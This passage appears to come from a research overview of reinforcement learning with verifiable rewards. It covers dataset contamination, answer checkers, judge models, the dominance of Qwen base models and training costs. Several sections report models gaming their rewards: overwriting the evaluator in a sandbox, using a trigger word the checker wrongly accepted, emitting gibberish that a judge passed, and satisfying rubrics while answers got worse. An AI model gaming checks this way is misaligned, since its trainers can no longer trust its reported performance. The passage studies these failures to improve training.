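He, Liang and colleagues (2025), at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tried to avoid reusing the same sources. For *DeepMath-103K*, they took most of their material from Math StackExchange, where people ask and answer mathematics questions in informal prose. They added NuminaMath for variety, bringing the total to 2.87 million raw questions.

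They compared each question with the five most similar problems from 14 benchmarks, and discarded it if a judge model found a duplicate or paraphrase. In the raw pool, this check found matches for 76.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems and 90 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. The AIME figure is probably too high. One published match pairs a question about all the routes across a 20-by-20 grid with an AIME problem about paths on an 8-by-8 grid that turn exactly four times, which is a different problem.

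Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each remaining question's difficulty six times, and the researchers kept those that averaged at least 5 on a scale used for competition problems. GPT-4o then rewrote conversational questions so that each had a single answer. R1 solved every problem three times, and the researchers kept a problem only if all three answers matched each other and the original answer, if there was one. This left 95,000 problems, and the researchers added 8,000 easier ones from SimpleRL. About 82,800 problems in the final set appeared in none of the six other datasets they compared.

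The work took $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and 127,000 hours of processor time, although part of that went to generating R1 solutions that RLVR does not need.

New sources did not end leakage. Huang and colleagues found a DeepMath problem that closely matches one in BeyondAIME, a benchmark outside He and colleagues' list. *MathArena* (2025) lists Math StackExchange posts that resemble six of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, so even new contests can overlap with the site.

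The new problems also gave no consistent advantage in training. When Huang and colleagues used the same settings for each decontaminated dataset, DeepMath had the best average of the five existing sets on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, by a few tenths of a point. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 25.1 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for DAPO-Math-17k, whose problems come from AoPS. Contest problems may be better preparation for benchmarks made largely of contest problems. A group that wanted a high AIME score had little reason to use anything else, and Huang and colleagues found that later datasets rarely included the StackExchange problems, even though cleaned versions were already available in DeepMath.

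## How automatic checkers decide what can be trained on

Contest problems also appealed to replicators because a short program and a free library could grade the answers. But such a program can only compare an answer with a stored one or run code against tests, which limited what anyone could train on.

### Checking a mathematics answer

Hugging Face introduced Math-Verify, a free checker for mathematics, in late January 2025, within about a week of R1's release. Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, a copy of the project's documentation, describes three steps:

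1. **Extraction.** The program searches the rollout for a final answer, trying the most specific search patterns first. If a pattern matches several times, it starts with the last match. The documentation recommends telling the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box and giving the box priority.
2. **Parsing.** The program removes layout commands and units, so that "10 cm" becomes 10. It then converts what remains into an expression that SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can work with.
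3. **Comparison.** It compares the result with the stored answer as text and as an expression, so that a + b matches b + a. If these don't match, it compares their numerical values and tries to simplify the difference between them to zero.

A checker that compares text would reject 7√0.5 when the stored answer is 7√(1/2), even though the two are equal. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists this pair among the mistakes of the company's previous checker, which also required every answer to end with a fixed sentence. When Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 models on 1,324 hard MATH problems, the average score rose by 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek's almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers, which the old checker could not extract.

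Math-Verify's documentation recommends stricter settings for training than for testing. For example, it advises against repairing faulty LaTeX, so that the model has to learn to write valid LaTeX. By default, Math-Verify rejects an inequality when the stored answer is an interval, because otherwise a model could "solve" an inequality by copying it from the question.

The checker in TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library from PyTorch, uses Math-Verify if it is installed. Otherwise it uses a cruder check that removes surrounding spaces and compares the text, so the same training script can reward different answers on different machines.

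### Checking a program

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that it returns 0 for an input of 0, 1 for 1, and 55 for 10. A rollout usually has to pass every test to earn the reward, though some teams give partial credit.

Code that a model writes during training may loop forever or delete files. The checker therefore runs it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, and stops it after a time limit. A correct program can still fail if its method is too slow or the machine is too busy to finish it in time.

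The sandbox also has to keep the model's code away from the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Wu and Tang in which the model's code could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The small model Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9 per cent of its rollouts and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems.

A program can also pass without tampering if the tests are weak. For example, one that returns 55 for every input above 1 would pass all three Fibonacci tests. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass@k scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell by up to 28.9 per cent when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests. Rajan searched for faulty patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and found one for 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks.

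Programming data is harder to prepare than mathematics data because weak tests let incorrect programs pass. One correct stored answer is enough to check a mathematics problem, but a programming problem needs enough tests to catch mistakes in future solutions.

### The mathematics that drops out

Proofs, which Big-Math's filters removed, are only one of several kinds of mathematics that a rule cannot mark reliably:

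| Kind of problem | Difficulty for a rule-based checker |
|---|---|
| Proofs | The argument is the answer, so there is no final value to compare |
| Constructions, such as finding a function with certain properties | Many different answers are correct |
| Questions in several parts | A single reward has to cover several answers |
| Multiple-choice questions | A model can guess the answer |
| Answers that are equations, matrices, sets or piecewise functions | The same object can take many written forms |
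| Explanations and definitions | The answer is ordinary prose |

Guessing is a serious problem with multiple-choice questions because each question gets several rollouts. With five options and eight random guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent. GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

DAPO rewrote its questions to have whole-number answers. One way to do this, familiar from AIME, is to ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, so that 3/8 becomes 11, which almost any checker can mark. But a model that wrongly arrives at 5/6 will also answer 11 and earn the reward.

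In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has moved towards numbers, multiple-choice options and short expressions because these answers are easy to check. Researchers in mathematics and physics more often need a formula or a matrix. In one of the paper's examples, a SymPy-based checker rejected −4in when the stored answer was −4ni, partly because the letters were in a different order.

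In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that only 0.1 per cent of the answers sampled from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math used set or interval notation. Xin had to write artificial examples to have enough to test. Earlier selection probably explains part of this shortage, since GSM8K consists of word problems with numerical answers. A model trained on these datasets would get almost no practice with sets or intervals, even though Math-Verify supports both.

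Proofs can be used for training if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. Each problem also needs a formal version, and Lean cannot check whether that version means the same as the original question. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

### The cost of a check

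He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, give enough detail to work out the number of checks in a typical run. They trained models for 600 steps with 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, and used Math-Verify for the reward:

$$128 \times 8 \times 600 = 614{,}400 \text{ checks}$$

Rule-based checks run on ordinary processors. Xin's audit made 307,420 of them on five machines without graphics processors, allowing up to five seconds for each. Even if all 614,400 checks in the training run took the full five seconds, they would need about 850 hours on a single processor core. Most should finish far sooner, and a training machine has many cores to share the work. The run took about 1,280 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, so rule-based checking adds very little computation.

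The compute a judge model uses depends mainly on how much text it reads. He, Ye and colleagues limited each rollout to 8,192 tokens, so a judge that read every rollout in full would process up to 5.03 billion tokens, plus the questions and stored answers. If it read only the question, the stored answer and the model's final answer, perhaps 300 tokens per rollout, the total would be 184 million.

At $1 per million input tokens, the full reading would cost up to about $5,030 and the short one about $184. A judge that reasons for 500 tokens before each verdict would also write 307 million tokens, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. Many groups can afford the short reading, but they would have to pay again each time they repeated the experiment.

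A team can save money by running a small judge itself and using it only for answers that the rules reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which lengthened training by 25.7 per cent. The same increase would add about 330 GPU-hours to the run by He, Ye and colleagues. Xu and colleagues used TinyV, a judge of the same size, in the same way, and Gupta and Joshi put the extra time per step at only 6 per cent.

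### How often rules are wrong

Rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after confirming that they agreed closely with human ones. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. However, the checkers accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on the harder Skywork-OR1 set. On a general science set, Math-Verify accepted 47 per cent of correct answers.

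Rejecting a correct answer can harm training as well as waste a rollout. Suppose a model solves a problem in all eight rollouts but writes one answer in a form that the checker rejects. The group should provide no learning signal, because all eight answers are correct. Instead, GRPO treats the rejected answer as a rare failure and penalizes it more strongly than it rewards any of the other seven.

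To find the causes, Xin rewrote known answers without changing their meaning and counted how many versions each checker accepted. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8 per cent for Math-Verify set to read plain expressions to 95.2 per cent for a simple text-cleaning program from an earlier DeepSeek project. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted 79.9 per cent. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of its failures, so it could accept a fraction but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop.

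Models produce some of Xin's rewrites more often than others, so these percentages are not error rates for real training runs. For example, a model that boxes its answer will usually put the full stop outside the box. Researchers still need to report a checker's settings, because two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the rewrites.

One of Xin's four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted answers that were off by one every time the stored answer was 10,000 or more, and never below that. AIME answers are at most 999, so this fault would not affect them.

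When the Bespoke-Stratos developers replaced a rule-based check of mathematics answers with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, the share of R1's solutions they kept for fine-tuning rose from 25 to 73 per cent, according to Zhang and colleagues. If every solution the judge kept was correct, the rules had recognised only about a third of the correct ones. That is far below the 86 per cent that Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured, so either the rules rejected unusually many correct answers or the judge accepted some wrong ones.

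### What the errors do to training

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the checker rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. With a perfect checker, correct answers earn 1 more than wrong ones on average. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors reduce this difference to

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

J is the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that rejects 14 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.86, so training still clearly favours correct answers. When J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of this effect but not its direction.

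In another study from the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which corresponds to a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, so J alone cannot predict the result. Some Qwen models have improved with rewards unrelated to correctness.

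Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. In an experiment on arithmetic problems described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reward any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker. Another trigger worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to exploit it.

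A team may not notice from its training records that its checker is accepting wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is generally not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. The paper proposes having someone audit a sample of answers and using the results to correct the training.

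Contest mathematics largely avoids this danger, because a model cannot easily get a rule to accept the wrong whole number. The remaining errors are mostly correct answers that the rule rejects, and these lower benchmark scores only slightly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR and reached an average of 55.0 per cent on six benchmarks with rules alone, compared with 57.3 per cent when a small judge model reviewed the rejected answers. Xu and colleagues found a similar gain of about 2.6 points. With xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, the gain over Math-Verify was only 0.8 points.

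A group could check mathematics answers with free rules and lose perhaps two or three points. The loss was larger in general science, where Huang, Zeng and colleagues gained 3.6 points by adding a judge. This gave researchers with little money a good reason to stay with mathematics.

Most of this evidence comes from the same narrow setup it helps explain. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

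### Judge models for free-form answers

A judge model can mark answers that rules cannot, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. By the formula above, J was about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge.

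Using a stronger model as the judge improves accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed and people could agree on the right verdict, and o3 was correct in 94 per cent of them. They then used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to generate 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers were equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The model attempted each problem eight times, and they stored its most common answer if at least five attempts agreed.

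Four models trained on this set, with rewards from a strong 120-billion-parameter judge, improved by 7 to 18 points on a benchmark of similar problems and by 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024. One was derived from Llama, so the gains were not limited to Qwen. The missing kinds of mathematics were therefore suitable for RLVR with a capable judge, but this judge was far larger than most models that replicators trained.

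A smaller model can learn the narrower task of deciding whether two answers match. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to do this. Among answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones it recognised from 49 to 62 per cent. After about 450 steps of training with this judge, the reward rose suddenly while accuracy as graded by GPT-4o fell. The model being trained had begun to output a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct.

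xVerify held up better. It gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning first, which leaves less opportunity to mislead it. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the model reached 21.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 per cent with rules alone. The difference amounts to about two of the 30 problems, so the close agreement with GPT-4o is the stronger evidence.

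Researchers can also train without a judge by rewarding the model according to the probability it assigns to the stored answer after its own reasoning. RLPR, one such method, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions this score distinguished correct from incorrect responses much better than rules did. It still gives too little credit to a correct answer worded differently from the stored one.

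### Rubrics

Some answers, such as medical advice, have no single reference to match. For these, researchers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A judge model checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward combines the results. With ten criteria per response, each checked separately, a run of 614,400 rollouts would need over six million judge calls. Checking all ten in one call reduces that number, but someone still has to write good criteria for every question.

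Gupta and Joshi cite a result from Gunjal and colleagues on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Models scored 35.9 when the people or programs writing the rubrics could see a reference answer, and 32.0 when they could not. Having a good answer in advance helped even in a subject where questions have no single correct response.

Models can exploit rubrics too. In a medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, also from the survey, a weak judge credited the model with meeting more criteria as training went on. Stronger models checked these new credits and found that the share that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 per cent. A strong judge did not show this trend. But when judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria while its answers became worse in ways the list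 did not cover.

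## Why most projects started from Qwen

Replicators chose Qwen for practical reasons. Alibaba had released base models in many sizes, and they were already good at mathematics, which makes learning in RLVR faster and cheaper. The ease of checking answers explains the preference for mathematics but not for Qwen, because a rule-based checker can mark answers from any model.

### Sizes, base checkpoints and licences

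The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the model series that nearly all the replicators used. The team released a base model and an instruction-tuned model at each of seven sizes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers the next generation.

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models, in billions of parameters | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 |
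| Open mixture-of-experts models | None | 30 and 235 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, except the 3B (Qwen Research) and 72B (Qwen) | Apache 2.0 |
| Pretraining text | 18 trillion tokens | About 36 trillion tokens |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them (22 billion of the 235 billion in the largest Qwen3).

This range of sizes let researchers find mistakes on a very small model and then repeat the experiment on a larger one from the same family. The Qwen team had left the 3-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter sizes out of the previous generation, but brought them back because they suited people with limited resources and few other open families offered them. Larger projects such as DAPO started from the 32-billion-parameter base model, and TinyZero used the 3-billion-parameter one despite its more restrictive licence.

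The base checkpoints were essential for anyone who wanted to repeat R1-Zero, since DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

### Mathematics in pretraining

Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2, and the Qwen team increased the share of technical material. The team used Qwen2 models to sort web pages by subject, then cut back on e-commerce, social media and entertainment in favour of science and technology. It also added the training data from its specialist mathematics and programming models, along with synthetic text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Two 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models generated the synthetic text, and reward models filtered it. The "Qwen2.5 Technical Report" does not give the fraction of the tokens that was mathematics.

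The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, the specialist mathematics series, used their previous mathematics model to write additional pretraining data, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). Several replicators started from the 7-billion-parameter model in this series.

The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code for training Qwen3. The team first trained Qwen3 on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion more with a higher proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data.

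The results were visible before any reinforcement learning. These are the scores in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* for base models on MATH, with four worked examples in the prompt:

| Base model | MATH score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 |

Qwen2.5-3B matched a Llama model more than twenty times its size, although contamination may account for part of that result. A group with a few processors could train the Qwen model but not the larger Llama model.

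### Why a good start makes training cheaper

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward. Suppose a model earns the reward on a particular problem with probability p, and its eight rollouts are independent. All eight succeed with probability p⁸, and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The group therefore carries a signal with probability

$$S(p) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

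| Success rate p | Groups that carry a signal | Rollouts needed per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has to generate about twelve times as many rollouts for each useful group as one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Larger groups do not avoid the extra rollouts, because getting a signal from 94 per cent of groups at a 1 per cent success rate would take about 284 rollouts per problem.

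When the success rate is low, learning is slow at first but can accelerate. A lone correct rollout gets a large advantage, and if training raises the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the share of useful groups more than quadruples. A researcher can also raise the success rate by choosing easier problems.

A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50 per cent but gets no training signal. More generally, because S is concave, problems with varied success rates yield fewer useful groups than the formula gives for their average success rate.

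### The same recipe on ten base models

The broadest comparison, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), trained ten base models with GRPO and nearly identical settings. Each model got about 8,000 problems from GSM8K or MATH, with eight rollouts per problem and a reward for correctness alone. However, the difficulty of the problems had to vary. The easy set combined GSM8K with the easiest level of MATH, the medium set used MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set used levels 3 to 5. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

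| Base model | Training problems | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
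| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

Every model improved. The Qwen models gained 15.5 points on average, compared with 16.2 for the other four models. They finished higher because they started higher. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, ended well above Llama-3.1-8B.

The averages also don't show which benchmarks improved. Llama's score on GSM8K doubled to 79.2 per cent, but its average over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, the benchmark that replicators quoted most, stayed at 0.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.3 to 15.6 per cent on AIME. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only the two Qwen ones made real progress on that benchmark. Mistral-Small-24B reached 13.1 per cent, so models from other families could improve on it too, but that model is three times as large.

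The hard set was too hard for Mistral-7B. Its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. This is unsurprising, because Mistral-7B solved 4.2 per cent of MATH-500 before training, and by the formula at most 29 per cent of groups would carry a signal at that average. For Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 64.6 per cent, the limit is 97 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B learned most from the hard set and least from the easy one.

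The weaker models were also more sensitive to other settings. When Zeng and colleagues penalised any answer that was not in a box, training pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards the required format and its performance did not improve. They also gave Llama, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models a simpler prompt, because a more elaborate one led to irrelevant text and unstable training. A group that tried Llama with settings that suited Qwen2.5-7B could easily have concluded that RLVR did not work on it.

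The study also supports starting from base checkpoints. Mistral-Small-24B averaged 49.6 per cent when reinforcement learning began from the base model, 44.6 per cent when 20 steps of instruction tuning came first, and 34.0 per cent when 4,000 steps did. The tuning used general instruction data with conventional responses, so the result does not apply to models distilled from R1's long solutions.

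Qwen was less suitable for studying how reasoning habits emerge. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a failed approach. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already showed these habits at the start of training and changed little. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking went from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in about half.

### Prompt templates

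The way a researcher words the prompt can change a base model's score as much as reinforcement learning does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared templates, the fixed text that researchers put around each question. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering, and Qwen's own template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning:

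| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The Llama and DeepSeek models in the study answered more reliably with the R1 template, as one would expect of base models. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining text contained questions joined directly to their answers, which would make these base models resemble instruction-tuned ones. They could not check this because the text is not public.

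Qwen was convenient because it could answer questions before a replicator had trained it to. That ability also made the gains from training easy to overstate. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on suitable problems, it reached about 40 per cent with any of the templates. That is 32 points above its initial score with the R1 template, but only 7 points above its initial score on the bare question. Much of the apparent improvement came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

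Liu and colleagues also measured pass@8 on 500 problems from MATH, using the template that worked best for each model. The Qwen2.5 models scored highest, above even the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. They thought this might partly explain why most replications used Qwen2.5.

### Qwen and Llama at Countdown

Two models that start with similar scores may still learn at different rates, so initial accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Success depends more on trying combinations than on mathematical knowledge.

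Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps with PPO, using four rollouts per problem. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

One proposed explanation is that Qwen already had useful habits for reinforcement learning to strengthen. The Qwen base model checked results, backtracked from failed attempts, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target, each more often than Llama did. Even Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

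To test the idea, they briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before reinforcement learning, a step they called priming. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama then improved as much as Qwen or more. When the examples had an empty chain of reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real examples, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone were not enough.

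Llama did equally well after priming on solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers. This suggests that it had learned how to search for solutions, not the solutions themselves.

Priming used the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general material. They had Qwen2.5-32B select mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers. They also made a control set from pages that showed little of the habits. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, while a Llama trained on the control set improved little. Since a Qwen model rewrote both sets, Qwen's writing style alone cannot explain the difference.

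This is strong evidence that the habits matter in Countdown, because adding them changed the result. But contest mathematics also requires knowledge, and the experiment tested only one pair of small models.

### Giving Llama more mathematics

Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved the original Llama-3.2-3B on contest problems but worked much better on versions with additional mathematical pretraining.

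In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this on a larger scale. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on the same roughly 8,000 MATH problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose. Llama typically gave an empty boxed answer and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

They then trained Llama on another 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages before reinforcement learning. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a carefully filtered collection, produced large gains. FineMath-4plus produced only small ones and did not stop the repetition. Adding mathematical text was not enough by itself in their setup, although Liu and colleagues had obtained a clear benefit from a FineMath-trained Llama with a different prompt and a modified version of GRPO.

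Llama checkpoints trained on 70 billion and 100 billion extra tokens had similar benchmark scores before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. A base model's benchmark score is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it will improve with reinforcement learning.

For the final models, Wang and colleagues used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, followed by 20 billion tokens in one of three mixtures. These are the MATH-500 scores of the 3-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning:

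| Stage | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 22.4 |
| After 20 billion more, with long solutions | 25.8 |
| After 20 billion more, with long and short solutions | 30.8 |
| After 20 billion more, with short solutions | 31.4 |

The version with long solutions had the lowest score of the three before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, while the other two performed slightly worse.

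The total of 220 billion tokens is only about 1.2 per cent of what Qwen2.5 received in pretraining, so much of Qwen's advantage came from the content of the models' training data. But 30 per cent of the final mixture for the best version came from collections of solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning models. That version was therefore partly trained by distillation, so its success does not show that mathematical web text alone would close the gap.

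A group that preferred Llama would have had to repeat this preparation, which Qwen2.5 did not need, or wait for someone to publish the result.

### How adoption reinforced itself

Once the first projects had used Qwen, later ones could reuse their work. The clearest evidence is in the papers' accounts of their own methods:

| Study | What it reused |
|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | TinyZero's training code, which its developers had used on Qwen2.5-3B |
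| Liu and colleagues | Qwen's prompt template, which an earlier replication had also used |
| Zeng and colleagues | An evaluation script adapted from the Qwen2.5-Math project |
| Wang and colleagues | The SimpleRL-Zoo problems chosen for Qwen, and a prompt adapted from Open-Reasoner-Zero |

All of these projects except Liu and colleagues' also used verl, a free reinforcement-learning library. It works with other models, so its popularity does not by itself favour Qwen. The prompts and problem sets are more likely to favour it, because researchers had chosen them for Qwen models.

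Some of Llama's failure may have come from training on problems that were too hard for it (see the last row). Wang and colleagues trained their original Llama model on MATH levels 3 to 5. SimpleRL-Zoo had used that set for the stronger Qwen models but the easy set for Llama-3.1-8B, which improved. The comparison is indirect because the two Llama models differ in size and generation.

Published scores probably had a similar effect. A researcher with a new algorithm needs results to compare it with, and most existing results were for Qwen2.5 models. With Qwen, the researcher could copy scores from other papers instead of rerunning every earlier method, as Llama would have required. Reviewers may also have expected comparisons on Qwen. These are inferences from the incentives, since none of these studies collected researchers' reasons for picking a model. Many researchers could have chosen Qwen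 independently because it scored well.

Habit and shared tools may have kept researchers using Qwen even after a comparable alternative appeared. The OctoThinker models offered one at small sizes from June 2025, yet nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's 2026 survey used Qwen. This is only weak evidence, because some of those studies began earlier and OctoThinker never offered Qwen's range of sizes.

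Teaching materials have since helped make Qwen the default for newcomers. Sebastian Raschka's textbook on building a reasoning model from scratch, discussed in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), starts from a Qwen3 base model, so readers who follow the exercises will learn RLVR on Qwen.

### Open base models in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had more base models to choose from than replicators had in early 2025. Besides Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, they could use Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3, Mistral-Small-24B, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the OctoThinker models and Olmo 3. Few of these families cover as many sizes as Qwen. DeepSeek's base model was still far too large for most groups, and the smallest Llama 4 has 109 billion parameters.

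Qwen3 also includes small base models, and outside groups have trained several of them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that the 4-billion-parameter base model performs about as well as Qwen2.5-7B, and the 8-billion one about as well as Qwen2.5-14B. A group that switched to Qwen3 could therefore start from a smaller model with similar ability.

It is less certain whether Qwen still released base checkpoints with its newest models. Part of Verma's book covers the architecture of Qwen3.5, a later generation, but a company can publish an architecture without releasing the base weights. The finished model alone would be of little use for repeating R1-Zero. Even if Qwen had stopped releasing base checkpoints, researchers could keep using the Qwen3 base models, because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable.

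## What a training run costs and how budgets limited experiments

Checking a math answer with a rule costs almost nothing, so nearly all the cost of a typical RLVR run comes from processors. Researchers measure this cost in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor (GPU) used for one hour. Model size determines how many GPUs a run needs, and the number and length of the rollouts largely determine how long it takes.

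### Memory

At half precision each parameter takes up two bytes, so just running a model takes about 2 GB of memory per billion parameters. Full fine-tuning takes around 16 GB per billion, according to a rule of thumb that Jiang and colleagues give in an appendix. The usual breakdown is 2 GB for the weights, 2 GB for the gradients (which are used to work out how to change each weight) and 12 GB for the optimizer, which stores two running averages and a more precise copy for each weight.

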